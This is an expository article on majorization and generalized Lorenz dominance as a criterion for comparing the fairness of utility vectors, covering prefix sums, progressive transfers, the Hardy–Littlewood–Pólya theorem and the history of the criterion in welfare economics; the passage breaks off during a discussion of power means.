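# Majorization as a Fairness Criterion for Utility Vectors

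## How can outcomes be compared when people disagree about the welfare function?

Majorization is a relation between two lists of numbers that have the same length and the same total. One list majorizes another when it is at least as spread out, meaning that for every k, its k smallest numbers add up to no more than the other list's k smallest. Economists have used the relation since about 1970 to compare distributions of income. Computer scientists use it to judge how fairly a procedure divides things like network bandwidth, the gains from trade or the chances of a kidney transplant.

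People choosing between two distributions of well-being often cannot agree on how much weight to give the worst-off relative to the total. Majorization, with its extension to distributions with different totals, identifies the comparisons that this disagreement does not affect.

### Outcomes and welfare functions

Suppose a decision affects n people. An outcome vector (u1, ..., un) lists each person's utility, a number that measures how well the outcome serves that person. What utility measures depends on the problem. In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026), it is the probability that an exchange program finds a match for a given patient and donor. In *Fair Price Discrimination* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2023), it is a buyer's expected surplus, where surplus is the value of the good to the buyer minus the price. Adding utilities across people requires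 the substantial assumption that they are on a common scale.

A welfare function W turns an outcome vector into a single number, and a higher number means a better outcome. Three properties narrow the set of functions worth considering.

A welfare function is symmetric if its value stays the same when people swap their utilities. For example, it gives (2, 10) and (10, 2) the same value. A function that counts the first person's utility double is not symmetric.

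A welfare function is monotone if its value never falls when someone's utility rises and nobody's falls. A function that favors equality strongly enough can violate this condition. For example, the sum of utilities minus twice the gap between the highest and the lowest is 12 for (4, 4, 4) but 11 for (4, 4, 5), although nobody is worse off in the second outcome.

A concave welfare function W rates an average of two outcome vectors at least as high as the average of their ratings: W(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ tW(x) + (1 − t)W(y) for every t between 0 and 1. Concavity alone has little to do with equality between people, but it favours balance when W is also symmetric. Symmetry gives (2, 10) and (10, 2) the same rating, and their average is (6, 6), so concavity requires W(6, 6) to be at least W(2, 10).

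Goel and Meyerson (2004), in *Simultaneous Optimization via Approximate Majorization for Concave Profits or Convex Costs*, argue in the other direction. They write that it seems natural to call an allocation (x1, x2) exactly as fair as (x2, x1) and less fair than an even split of the same total, and they conclude that maximizing fairness should amount to maximizing some symmetric concave function. This doesn't quite follow, because the product of the utilities also fits the intuition (6 × 6 exceeds 2 × 10) but is not concave. It is 0 at (0, 0) and 4 at (2, 2), which average to 2, but only 1 at the midpoint (1, 1). The gap does no harm in this case, because the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product, is concave and ranks outcomes in the same order. Both the product and the geometric mean are called Nash welfare.

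The sum, the minimum and the geometric mean all have the three properties, at least for nonnegative utilities. They can still disagree about everything. Consider three outcomes for three people:

| Outcome | Minimum | Geometric mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| (2, 6, 10) | 2 | 4.93 | 18 |
| (1, 2, 20) | 1 | 3.42 | 23 |

A planner who cares only about the worst-off person picks (4, 4, 4). A planner who adds up utilities picks (1, 2, 20), where one person holds nearly all of the total. A planner who ranks by the geometric mean picks the outcome in between. None of them has miscalculated or violated any of the three requirements, so the requirements cannot settle the dispute. Banerjee and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to choose one welfare function from the many candidates.

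The same problem arises with real distributions. In *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, Schwartz and Winship used Simon Kuznets's figures on individual incomes around 1950 to rank twelve countries by four standard indices of inequality. The coefficient of variation and the standard deviation of log income disagreed on 28 of the 66 pairs of countries. India ranked eleventh by the Gini coefficient and third by the standard deviation of logs, while Sweden ranked fourth and eleventh, respectively. Choosing an index is like choosing a welfare function, because each index gives more weight to some parts of the distribution than to others. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, had already recognized that the right measure depends on an assumption about how welfare grows with income. If welfare grows with the logarithm of income, the measure is built on the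 geometric mean. If welfare approaches a ceiling as income grows, it is built on the harmonic mean.

*Stochastic Orders in Welfare Economics* (Le Breton, 1991) reports a theorem by Le Breton and Alain Trannoy that limits how people can merge their differing views into a compromise ranking. Suppose each expert on a panel has a complete ranking of income distributions by inequality, and all agree that a transfer from a richer to a poorer person reduces inequality. No rule can combine their rankings into another of the same kind if it must also follow the experts where they are unanimous, compare any two distributions using only the experts' rankings of those two, and never simply copy one expert. The theorem concerns inequality rankings and relies on demanding conditions, especially the pairwise one, so it does not rule out every compromise. But a compromise has to give up at least one property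 that looked reasonable.

### Keeping only the unanimous rankings

When people disagree about the welfare function, outcomes can still be compared by accepting only the rankings shared by a whole class of welfare functions. Outcome x then counts as at least as good as outcome y when W(x) ≥ W(y) for every W in the class. In Le Breton's economic version of the problem, a planner who has only partial information about people's welfare gets only a partial order on distributions. The resulting order is transitive but usually incomplete, since a pair is left unranked if even one function in the class ranks it in the opposite order from the rest.

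How many pairs it ranks depends on the class. Take (2, 6, 10) as the fixed point of comparison and let the class shrink.

If the class contains every monotone function, x is at least as good as y only when no individual is worse off under x. The outcome (3, 6, 10) meets this condition, but (10, 6, 3) does not, because the third person's utility drops from 10 to 3.

If the welfare function must also be symmetric, it does not matter who gets which utility, so we can sort both lists before comparing them entry by entry. Now (10, 6, 3) also passes, because it sorts to (3, 6, 10). But (5, 6, 8) still fails, because its largest entry, 8, is less than 10, the largest entry of (2, 6, 10).

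If the welfare function must also be concave, (5, 6, 8) can be ranked too. Its best-off person has 2 units less, but its worst-off person has 3 more, so welfare is no lower under any symmetric, monotone, concave function. There are infinitely many such functions, so we can't check them one by one, but comparing a short list of sums is enough.

### Prefix sums, majorization and dominance

The kth prefix sum of x, written P_k(x), is the sum of its k smallest entries. P_1(x) is the utility of the worst-off person, P_2(x) is the combined utility of the two worst-off, and P_n(x) is the total. An outcome for n people has n prefix sums, and computing them requires only sorting and adding.

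Majorization compares two vectors with equal totals. The vector y majorizes x if P_n(y) = P_n(x) and P_k(y) ≤ P_k(x) for every k. In that case y is at least as unequal as x, because for every k the poorest k people in y have no more in total than the poorest k in x.

Most choices between outcomes involve different totals, so the requirement that totals be equal must be dropped. The outcome x dominates y if P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) for every k from 1 to n. When the totals are equal, x dominates y exactly when y majorizes x. Mosler, in *Majorization in Economic Disparity Measures*, calls the general relation weak supermajorization, and economists know it as generalized Lorenz dominance. *Stable and Fair Random Allocations in a Two-Sided Discrete-Concave Market* (2026) uses it to compare bundles of different total size, and the definition of fairness in *Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints*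 (2025) compares the sums of the k smallest utilities in the same way.

Here are the prefix sums of the three original outcomes and of two new ones:

| Outcome | P_1 | P_2 | P_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| (2, 6, 10) | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| (1, 2, 20) | 1 | 3 | 23 |
| (4, 6, 8) | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| (5, 6, 8) | 5 | 11 | 19 |

The outcomes (2, 6, 10) and (4, 6, 8) both add up to 18, and the first majorizes the second because its first two prefix sums, 2 and 8, are no larger than 4 and 10. Majorization in the strict sense requires equal totals, so it cannot compare (2, 6, 10) with (5, 6, 8), which has a larger total. Dominance can compare them, and (5, 6, 8) dominates (2, 6, 10) because its prefix sums 5, 11 and 19 exceed 2, 8 and 18. One outcome dominates another exactly when it is at least as good under every symmetric, monotone, concave welfare function. The planners who disagreed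 about the first table, and anyone else whose welfare function has these three properties, would therefore rank (5, 6, 8) at least as high as (2, 6, 10).

None of the three original outcomes dominates another. (4, 4, 4) has a larger P_1 than (2, 6, 10), the same P_2, and a smaller P_3. Both outcomes are ahead of (1, 2, 20) on P_1 and P_2 but behind it on P_3. The first table was enough to predict this, because the minimum is P_1 and the sum is P_n, so dominance cannot rank any pair that these two functions rank in opposite ways. With only two people, comparing the minimum and the sum is enough to determine dominance. With three or more, the sums in between can also prevent a ranking. For example, (3, 3, 13) has a higher minimum and a higher total than (2, 6, 10), but its two worst-off people have a total of 6, compared with 8 in (2, 6, 10).

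Whether the sums start from the smallest or the largest entries matters only when the totals differ. For equal totals, the k largest entries sum to the total minus P_{n−k}, so requiring smaller sums from the top is the same as requiring larger sums from the bottom. For unequal totals, the two methods can give different results. The prefix sums rank (5, 6, 8) above (2, 6, 10), but the sums from the top do not rank the pair, because they are 8, 14 and 19 for the first vector and 10, 16 and 18 for the second. Goel and Meyerson use sums from the top for burdens, such as machine loads, where less is better and the heaviest load is the natural concern. For utilities, where more is better, the sums from the bottom are the right ones.

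In standard mathematical usage, the more unequal vector majorizes the fairer one. *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* (2026) follows this convention and places more equitable vectors lower in the order. Other work on fairness reverses the order. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* writes x ≻ y when x is the fairer vector, whereas Mosler writes a ≻ b when a is the more unequal one. Some mathematicians also use "dominates" as a synonym of "majorizes", so that the more unequal vector dominates. Below, "majorizes" keeps its standard sense, but the fairer outcome always "dominates".

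### Progressive transfers

The definition by sums is easy to compute, but transfers better explain why majorization matters. A progressive transfer moves some utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one and leaves both within the range of their two original utilities.

Moving 2 units from the best-off person to the worst-off turns (2, 6, 10) into (4, 6, 8). P_1 rises from 2 to 4 and P_2 from 8 to 10, while P_3 stays at 18. In general, if a transfer of t from a better-off person to a worse-off one leaves everyone's rank unchanged, it adds t to each prefix sum that includes the recipient but not the donor, and leaves the others unchanged. No prefix sum falls, so the new outcome dominates the old one.

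The size of the transfer is limited because too large a transfer would increase inequality. Dalton noted that a transfer must not do more than reverse the positions of the two people, and that it has its greatest effect at half the difference between them. With utilities of 2 and 10, a transfer of 4 produces equality. A transfer of 6 produces 8 and 4, the same pair of utilities as a transfer of 2, but with the people swapped. A transfer of 8 exchanges their places, and a transfer of 9 leaves them at 11 and 1, further apart than they started.

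Conversely, whenever y majorizes x, a finite sequence of progressive transfers turns y into x, up to a relabelling of the people. Le Breton traces this result to G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya, and adds that the transfers can be chosen so that nobody overtakes anybody. Accepting majorization therefore requires no more than accepting progressive transfers repeatedly. When the totals differ, the only other kind of step needed is giving someone more at nobody's expense. For example, (2, 6, 10) becomes (5, 6, 8) after transferring 2 units from the top to the bottom and then adding 1 unit at the bottom. Mosler describes the combined effect as a total gain for the people below a poverty line, wherever the line is drawn. The individuals below the line may differ before and after, so this is a statement about positions.

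The original case for such transfers concerns income and does not carry over unchanged to utilities. Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* that moving income from a rich person to a poor person of similar temperament must raise the sum of satisfaction, because it lets the poor person meet more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. The entries of an outcome vector are already utilities, so a transfer between them leaves the sum unchanged, and a planner who maximizes the sum is indifferent to it. Anyone who thinks the transfer makes the outcome better must also hold that a unit of well-being counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. The criterion requires only the weaker condition that a progressive transfer never makes an outcome worse.

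### Lorenz curves as pictures of the prefix sums

Economists usually show these comparisons with Lorenz curves. A Lorenz curve orders people from poorest to richest and plots, for each fraction of the population, the share of the total that this poorest fraction holds. At k/n, the height of the curve is P_k(x) divided by P_n(x). Perfect equality gives the diagonal, and any inequality puts the curve below it. When two outcomes have the same total, one dominates the other in fairness exactly when its Lorenz curve is nowhere below the other's.

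The generalized Lorenz curve omits the division by the total. Its height at k/n is P_k(x)/n, so it ends at the average utility instead of at 100 percent. One outcome dominates another exactly when its generalized curve is nowhere below the other's, whatever the totals. The three outcomes from the first table show how much hangs on this difference:

| Outcome | Share of poorest third | Share of poorest two-thirds | Generalized curve at 1/3, 2/3 and 1 |
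|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) | 33% | 67% | 1.33, 2.67, 4.00 |
| (2, 6, 10) | 11% | 44% | 0.67, 2.67, 6.00 |
| (1, 2, 20) | 4% | 13% | 0.33, 1.00, 7.67 |

The ordinary Lorenz curves, which compare only shares, do not cross. By this measure, (4, 4, 4) is the most equal of the three and (1, 2, 20) the least, and few people would dispute that description. But it is no basis for choosing between outcomes, because dividing by the total removes all information about how much there is to share. For example, (1, 1, 1) has the same Lorenz curve as (4, 4, 4). The generalized curves keep this information, and they cross or change sides for every pair. This is another form of the failure of dominance found above.

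Relying on shares also assumes that multiplying everyone's income by the same factor leaves inequality unchanged. Schwartz and Winship adopt this as an axiom and expect that most people would accept it. Dalton did not accept it, and on his definition proportionate additions to all incomes reduce inequality. The generalized curve avoids the question because it shows such an increase simply as a gain.

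Lorenz curves often cross in practice. In the Kuznets data, Schwartz and Winship found that the curves crossed at least once for 50 of the 66 pairs of countries, so the criterion could rank only about a quarter of the pairs. This count is based on income shares. It would be different for generalized Lorenz curves, because a rich enough country's generalized curve can lie entirely above a poorer country's even when their share curves cross. Still, the count suggests that a unanimous ranking may leave many comparisons undecided.

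### Where the idea came from

Max Lorenz introduced his curve in 1905. In 1912 Arthur Pigou argued in *Wealth and Welfare* for transfers from richer to poorer, and in 1920 Dalton, citing Pigou, turned the idea into a test for measures of inequality. Dalton warned that the test applies only when the total and the number of people are both fixed, and then only to some pairs. Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya worked out the mathematics in 1929 and 1934, but as Mosler recounts, their results did not reach economics until the late 1960s. Serge-Christophe Kolm introduced them in a 1969 paper, and Anthony Atkinson followed independently in 1970. According to Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, Atkinson learned of Kolm's paper only after a journal had accepted his own. Atkinson showed that when two distributions have the same mean and their Lorenz curves do not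 cross, a whole class of welfare functions favors the one with the higher curve. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) call the result surprising, since economists had until then seen the curve mainly as a way of describing inequality. Partha Dasgupta, Amartya Sen and David Starrett extended the result in 1973 to welfare functions that are not sums. In 1983 Anthony Shorrocks extended it to distributions with different totals, which is the form that outcome vectors usually need.

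## Why does dominance satisfy every symmetric, monotone, concave welfare function?

For outcomes with equal totals, this follows from a theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya. Let x and y be outcome vectors for the same n people, with P_n(x) = P_n(y). Then P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) for every k if and only if W(x) ≥ W(y) for every symmetric concave welfare function W, whether or not W is monotone.

When the totals of x and y may differ, the theorem holds for a smaller class of welfare functions, and x dominates y exactly when W(x) ≥ W(y) for every symmetric, monotone, concave W.

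Monotonicity matters only when x and y have different totals. Total utility and its negative are both symmetric, and both are concave because they are linear. If the class includes both functions, x can be at least as good as y under every function only when the two totals are equal. Requiring monotonicity excludes the negative, which allows comparisons between a larger total and a smaller one. *Introduction to inequality and risk* (Gajdos and Weymark, 2012) describes the same difference between two papers in the September 1970 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, comparing risks, used all concave functions and could therefore compare only distributions with the same mean. Atkinson used only the increasing concave functions, so he could also compare distributions with different means.

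### A path from the dominated outcome to the fairer one

The proof shows that if x dominates y, then y can be turned into x through a series of simple steps, none of which lowers welfare. For example, x = (3, 4, 5) dominates y = (1, 3, 6) because the prefix sums of x (3, 7, 12) are larger than those of y (1, 4, 10).

The first step raises the largest entry of y until the totals are equal. Here the totals differ by 2, so (1, 3, 6) becomes (1, 3, 8). Welfare cannot fall, because W is monotone and no one's utility has decreased. The proof uses monotonicity only in this step.

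The extra utility has to go to the largest entry because that changes only the last prefix sum. Adding it to a smaller entry could raise an earlier prefix sum above that of the dominating vector. For example, (3, 4, 7) dominates (3, 3, 6), and their totals differ by 2. Adding 2 to one of the smallest entries of (3, 3, 6) gives (3, 5, 6). The two smallest entries now sum to 8, compared with 7 for (3, 4, 7), so (3, 4, 7) would no longer dominate at this step of the proof.

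The remaining steps are progressive transfers. Sort both vectors from smallest to largest and call the current vector z, which at this point is (1, 3, 8). If z differs from x, the equal totals mean that z is higher than x in some position. Let j be the first such position. Some earlier position must have z_i < x_i, since otherwise P_j(z) would exceed P_j(x). Let i be the closest such position before j. Move t = min(x_i − z_i, z_j − x_j) from the person in position j to the person in position i, which is just enough for one of them to reach the value that x has in that position.

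This transfer never makes anyone overtake anyone else, because the recipient ends no higher than x_i, the donor ends no lower than x_j, and all positions in between already match x. x also still dominates the new vector. The transfer adds t to the prefix sums P_i through P_{j−1} and leaves the others unchanged, and the corresponding prefix sums of x were larger by at least x_i − z_i ≥ t. Each transfer makes at least one more position match x and changes none that already matched. When only two positions still differ, the equal totals ensure that one transfer corrects both, so n − 1 transfers are always enough.

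Two transfers turn (1, 3, 8) into (3, 4, 5). The third position starts 3 too high, and the nearest position that is too low is the second, which is short by 1. Moving 1 unit from the third to the second gives (1, 4, 7). The third position is now 2 too high and the first is 2 too low, so moving 2 units from the third to the first gives (3, 4, 5).

| Outcome | Step | P_1 | P_2 | P_3 | Geometric mean | Sum of square roots |
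|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 6) | start | 1 | 4 | 10 | 2.62 | 5.18 |
| (1, 3, 8) | raise the largest entry by 2 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 2.88 | 5.56 |
| (1, 4, 7) | transfer 1 from third to second | 1 | 5 | 12 | 3.04 | 5.65 |
| (3, 4, 5) | transfer 2 from third to first | 3 | 7 | 12 | 3.91 | 5.97 |

No number in the table falls from one row to the next. For the transfers, this follows from symmetry and concavity. The outcome (1, 4, 7) is a weighted average of (1, 3, 8) and the same vector with the last two people swapped:

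(1, 4, 7) = 4/5 · (1, 3, 8) + 1/5 · (1, 8, 3).

By symmetry, W(1, 3, 8) = W(1, 8, 3). Since (1, 4, 7) is a weighted average of these two vectors, W(1, 4, 7) ≥ W(1, 3, 8) by concavity. The same argument works for any progressive transfer. If t moves from a person with b to a person with a < b, the new vector is a weighted average of the original and the vector with a and b swapped, with weight t/(b − a) on the swapped vector. In the last step this weight is 2/6, so (3, 4, 5) is two-thirds of (1, 4, 7) plus one-third of (7, 4, 1). A transfer of the whole difference puts all the weight on the swapped vector, so a swap is the extreme case of a progressive transfer.

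Together the steps give W(3, 4, 5) ≥ W(1, 4, 7) ≥ W(1, 3, 8) ≥ W(1, 3, 6) for every symmetric, monotone, concave W.

The proof can also start from the dominating vector. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* (2023), which studies how to divide items that people may like or dislike, gets from there to any other feasible vector through "inequitable transfers" and "utility losses", neither of which can raise welfare.

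Raising the largest entry can fail when utilities have a ceiling. Suppose they are probabilities, as in kidney exchange, and compare (0.2, 0.9) with (0.8, 0.8), which dominates it. Equalizing the totals would require raising 0.9 to 1.4, which is not a probability, so W may not be defined there. Goel and Meyerson instead lower the largest entries of the fairer vector. This turns (0.8, 0.8) into (0.55, 0.55), which has the same total as (0.2, 0.9) and can be reached from it by a transfer. Monotonicity gives W(0.8, 0.8) ≥ W(0.55, 0.55), and the transfer gives W(0.55, 0.55) ≥ W(0.2, 0.9). Every vector in this argument stays within the original range.

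### Doubly stochastic matrices

Mathematicians usually use matrices to state the theorem for equal totals. A square matrix is doubly stochastic if its entries are nonnegative and each row and column sums to 1. If x and y have equal totals, x dominates y exactly when x = Dy for some doubly stochastic matrix D.

Mosler reads the entry in row i and column j as the share of person j's holding that goes to person i. Each column adds up to 1, so everything gets handed out. Each row also adds up to 1, which stops the shares from piling up on one person. Without the row condition, everyone could give everything to the richest person, leaving holdings less equal than before.

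Carrying out the two transfers of the example one after the other gives the following matrix, with the resulting utilities in the last column:

| Recipient | Share from the person with 1 | Share from the person with 3 | Share from the person with 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2/3 | 1/15 | 4/15 | 3 |
| Second | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 4 |
| Third | 1/3 | 2/15 | 8/15 | 5 |

Each transfer is a mixture of leaving everyone in place and swapping two people. *An introductory review of the resource theory approach to thermodynamics* (2018), where the same theorem serves to compare physical states, calls such mixtures T-transforms. This review points out that carrying out several in a row produces a mixture of permutations, meaning rearrangements of the whole list. In the example the mixture is

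(3, 4, 5) = 8/15 · (1, 3, 8) + 2/15 · (1, 8, 3) + 4/15 · (8, 3, 1) + 1/15 · (3, 8, 1).

All four vectors on the right are rearrangements of (1, 3, 8), so a symmetric W rates them equally, and concavity gives W(3, 4, 5) ≥ W(1, 3, 8) in a single step. One outcome dominates another with the same total exactly when it is an average of the other's rearrangements. The six rearrangements of (1, 3, 8) are the corners of a hexagon in the plane of vectors that add up to 12. The outcomes with total 12 that dominate (1, 3, 8) are the points inside or on this hexagon, whose center is (4, 4, 4).

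If we have a doubly stochastic matrix but don't know which transfers produced it, we need Garrett Birkhoff's theorem to reach the same conclusion. Birkhoff showed that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only rearrange a list (*Contributions of Issai Schur to Analysis*, 2007).

The matrix is generally not unique, because different transfers can lead to the same outcome. The proof in *Hunter's positivity theorem and random vector norms* (2024) brings the largest entry to its final value first, then repeats the procedure on the remaining people. Applied to (1, 3, 8), it moves 3 units from the third person to the second, which gives (1, 6, 5), and then 2 units from the second to the first. The second person briefly has more than the third, but the result is again (3, 4, 5). The first row of the matrix is now 0.60, 0.16, 0.24 instead of roughly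 0.67, 0.07, 0.27. Only the existence of such a matrix, not its particular entries, is therefore relevant to fairness.

For nonnegative utilities with unequal totals, Mosler gives a similar condition using a doubly superstochastic matrix, meaning one whose entries are each at least as large as the corresponding entries of some doubly stochastic matrix. The excess represents growth in the total.

### Why a failed inequality means disagreement

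The converse also holds. If x does not dominate y, some symmetric, monotone, concave welfare function rates y strictly higher. One such function is the prefix sum of the k smallest utilities, for any k where that sum is larger for y than for x.

The kth prefix sum is the smallest total that any group of k people has:

P_k(u) = min over all groups S of k people of Σ_{i∈S} u_i.

The prefix sum P_k, which is the smallest total utility of any group of k people, is symmetric because swapping people only changes which group has which total. It is monotone because no group's total falls when someone gains and nobody loses. It is also concave. In an average of two outcomes, each group's total is the average of its totals in the two outcomes. Those totals are at least P_k of the first outcome and P_k of the second, so the group's total in the average is at least the average of the two prefix sums.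 This includes the poorest group, whose total is P_k of the average.

If P_k(x) < P_k(y) for some k, then W = P_k belongs to the class and ranks y above x. For example, the two poorest people have a total utility of 6 in (3, 3, 13) and 8 in (2, 6, 10), so a planner who maximizes that total prefers (2, 6, 10).

Goel and Meyerson use the same observation in their version of the theorem. It means that checking n functions is enough to cover an infinite class. If x is at least as good as y under P_1, ..., P_n, then the path from y to x exists, so x is at least as good as y under every other function in the class.

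### Three classes with the same ranking

Excluding prefix sums from the welfare functions we consider would not let us rank more pairs. They could seem unreasonable, since P_2 ignores 998 people in a population of a thousand, but a much smaller and more conventional class of welfare functions gives exactly the same ranking.

The symmetric, monotone, concave welfare functions include the sums W(u) = g(u1) + ... + g(un), where g is a concave function that never decreases. A planner who uses such a sum converts each person's utility into social value with g and adds up the results. Mosler mentions another interpretation, in which someone who is equally likely to end up in any of the n positions ranks outcomes by the expected value of g, so that concavity means aversion to risk.

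To show that this class is large enough, take the functions that count each person's utility only up to a cap γ, so that g(u) = min(u, γ). The prefix sums can be recovered from these capped sums:

P_k(u) = max over γ of [Σ min(u_i, γ) − (n − k)γ].

For any γ, the n − k best-off people contribute at most (n − k)γ to the capped sum, and the last term subtracts (n − k)γ. The k worst-off contribute at most their actual utilities, so the bracket is never larger than P_k(u). It equals P_k(u) when γ is the kth smallest utility. For (2, 6, 10) with k = 2 and γ = 6, the bracket is 2 + 6 + 6 − 6 = 8, which is P_2. If x has at least as large a capped sum as y for every γ, then its bracket is also at least as large for every γ, and so is the bracket's maximum, which is P_k. Hence P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) for every k, so x dominates y.

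Person i's shortfall below γ is γ − min(u_i, γ), which is zero if u_i is at least γ. A larger capped sum therefore means a smaller total shortfall, so x dominates y exactly when the total shortfall is no larger in x than in y for every γ. With a cap of 6, the capped sums for (3, 3, 13) and (2, 6, 10) are 12 and 14, and the total shortfalls are 6 and 4.

A capped sum gives no weight to utility above the cap, but adding a small multiple of each person's utility fixes this without reversing the ranking. With g(u) = min(u, 6) + 0.1u, the two outcomes score 13.9 and 15.8, and every gain in utility raises the score. Slightly smoothing the kink at the cap or adding a little curvature also preserves the ranking. Excluding functions that are flat, kinked or partly linear therefore does not make the dominance ranking any more complete.

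The class can also grow. A Schur-concave function is one that neither a progressive transfer nor a swap ever lowers. The path from (1, 3, 6) to (3, 4, 5) consists of one gain followed by transfers, so it cannot lower any function that is monotone and Schur-concave, whether or not the function is concave. This closes a circle of implications:

1. If x dominates y, then W(x) ≥ W(y) for every monotone Schur-concave W, by the path of gains and transfers.
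2. If that holds, then W(x) ≥ W(y) for every symmetric, monotone, concave W, because symmetric concave functions are Schur-concave.
3. If that holds, then Σ g(x_i) ≥ Σ g(y_i) for every concave g that never decreases, because these sums are symmetric, monotone and concave.
4. If that holds, then x dominates y, by the capped sums.

All three classes therefore give the same ranking, even though they contain different functions. The product of nonnegative utilities, for example, is Schur-concave but not concave. Mosler's version of the chain adds the class of symmetric, monotone, quasi-concave functions between the first two. Under a quasi-concave function, an average of two outcomes is never rated below the worse one.

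Philosophers and economists have argued at length about whether social welfare should be a sum of separate contributions from each person. The answer makes no difference for pairs that dominance ranks. For other pairs, requiring additivity doesn't settle the ranking while g is unspecified, because additive planners with different choices of g can disagree.

The three classes are no longer interchangeable when outcomes are random and the planner maximizes expected welfare. A planner who uses the product of the utilities prefers a coin toss between (0, 0) and (2, 2) to the certain outcome (1, 1). No concave function gives this preference, because its value at the average outcome is at least its expected value over the lottery. The distinction matters in *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal*, which studies the rule that gives each arriving resource to the eligible people who have least.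 The rule's guarantee against randomized rules covers symmetric concave objectives but fails for a Schur-concave objective that equals 1 when both of two people have more than 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

### When the preference is strict

Dominance guarantees only that x scores at least as high as y, so a function in the class may give both vectors the same value. In the table above, the minimum stays at 1 through the first three rows, and the total stays at 12 through the last three. The geometric mean and the sum of square roots rise at every step.

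Two outcomes dominate each other only when all their prefix sums are equal. One is then a rearrangement of the other, so every symmetric function rates them equally. If x dominates y and at least one prefix sum is strictly larger for x, no function in the class rates y above x, and at least one function, that prefix sum itself, rates x strictly higher.

The conditions that guarantee W ranks x strictly above y depend on whether their totals differ. If x has a larger total, W need only be symmetric, concave and strictly increasing whenever someone gains at nobody's expense. The first step on the path then raises welfare strictly, and the transfers that follow cannot lower it. If the totals are equal, W must rise strictly with such transfers. Le Breton and Trannoy (1987), in *Measures of Inequality As an Aggregation of Individual Preferences about Income Distribution*, state this version of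 the theorem for sums. Translated from inequality to welfare, x dominates y with at least one strict inequality exactly when Σ g(x_i) > Σ g(y_i) for every strictly concave g. A function is strictly concave if its value at an average of two different points is strictly above the average of its values at those points, as with the square root.

The matrix form of this result requires that the doubly stochastic matrix D produce a vector Dy that is not a rearrangement of y. A matrix that isn't a permutation can still leave y unchanged, for example by averaging the utilities of two people who are already equally well off.

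Strictness is also useful in practice when some feasible outcome dominates all the others. Maximizing the sum of g, for any one strictly increasing, strictly concave g, then yields that outcome or a rearrangement of it, because every other feasible outcome scores strictly less. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* proves a result of this kind. Maximizing the plain total might not yield the dominating outcome, since (1, 3, 8) and (3, 4, 5) both sum to 12.

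### From Atkinson to Shorrocks and Kakwani

Economists reached the full equivalence in stages. Atkinson's 1970 theorem says that, when two income distributions have equal means, one Lorenz-dominates the other exactly when it is ranked at least as high by every planner who adds up an increasing concave function of each person's income. Gajdos and Weymark point out that Atkinson did not require this function to be anyone's utility function. It could express how the planner values income, so the theorem also applies to vectors whose entries are already utilities.

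Atkinson also briefly considered distributions with unequal means. According to Gajdos and Weymark, he noted that unanimity requires the better distribution to have at least as high a mean, and that a higher mean together with a higher Lorenz curve is sufficient. The sufficient condition is not necessary. Going from (4, 4, 4) to (5, 5, 20) makes everyone better off, so it is an improvement under every monotone welfare function. But the poorest third's share drops from 33 to 17 percent, so the Lorenz curve is lower and Atkinson's sufficient condition does not apply.

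Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett (1973), in *Notes on the measurement of inequality*, showed that when means are equal, the ranking stays the same for all Schur-concave functions. Le Breton adds that they also rediscovered Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's theorem about transfers, which lets the result extend to this larger class.

Shorrocks in 1983 and Nanak Kakwani in 1984 used generalized Lorenz curves to cover distributions with unequal means. Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, call the result the Kakwani–Shorrocks theorem and restate it for utilities. They note that Shorrocks never stated it explicitly, although it follows from a corollary and some remarks in his paper. They also trace the version for a fixed number of people to Miodrag Tomić in 1949, and list Kolm, and Rothschild and Stiglitz, among those who proved versions before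 1983. Kakwani and Shorrocks appear to have been the first to apply the criterion to populations of different sizes.

Dominance can compare populations of different sizes if each is copied until the sizes match. To compare (3, 5) with (1, 4, 7), copy the first population three times and the second twice, which gives (3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5) and (1, 1, 4, 4, 7, 7). The first now dominates the second. This method assumes that copying a whole population leaves its welfare unchanged, so welfare has to be measured per person. Trannoy and Weymark consider this assumption questionable. If average utility in a poor country falls slightly while its Lorenz curve stays the same, welfare falls under this criterion even if the population has grown substantially.

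Under an alternative approach, adding a person at some critical level of utility c leaves welfare unchanged. We can then add people at that level to the smaller population until the sizes match. With c = 4, (3, 5) becomes (3, 4, 5), which dominates (1, 4, 7). With c = 2, it becomes (2, 3, 5), which has a higher minimum than (1, 4, 7) but a lower total, so neither dominates the other. When the populations are already the same size, c has no effect and the criterion is the same as before.

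## Which ideas of fairness does the criterion respect, and which does it exclude?

Dominance agrees with the sum of utilities, the minimum, and a wide range of compromises between the two. A rule can contradict dominance if it counts the people above a threshold, favors equality even when it benefits nobody, or gives some people stronger claims than others.

### Rules that agree with dominance

The minimum and the sum are the prefix sums P_1 and P_n, so a dominating outcome cannot score lower on either. Between them lie the power means. For positive utilities, the power mean with exponent p is

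M_p(u) = ((u1^p + ... + un^p) / n)^(1/p).

The power mean with p = 1 is the average, which ranks outcomes for a fixed number of people in the same order as the sum. The power mean approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p falls toward minus infinity. For every p ≤ 1, it ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of g(u_i), where g(u) = u^p/p, or ln u when p = 0. Because g is increasing and concave, every such power mean agrees with dominance.

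The exponent determines how much more a small gain counts when it goes to someone worse off. A gain to a person with utility 2 counts 5^(1−p) times as much as the same gain to a person with utility 10. That is the same amount at p = 1, five times as much at p = 0 and 25 times as much at p = −1. Lowering p changes which of three familiar outcomes wins:

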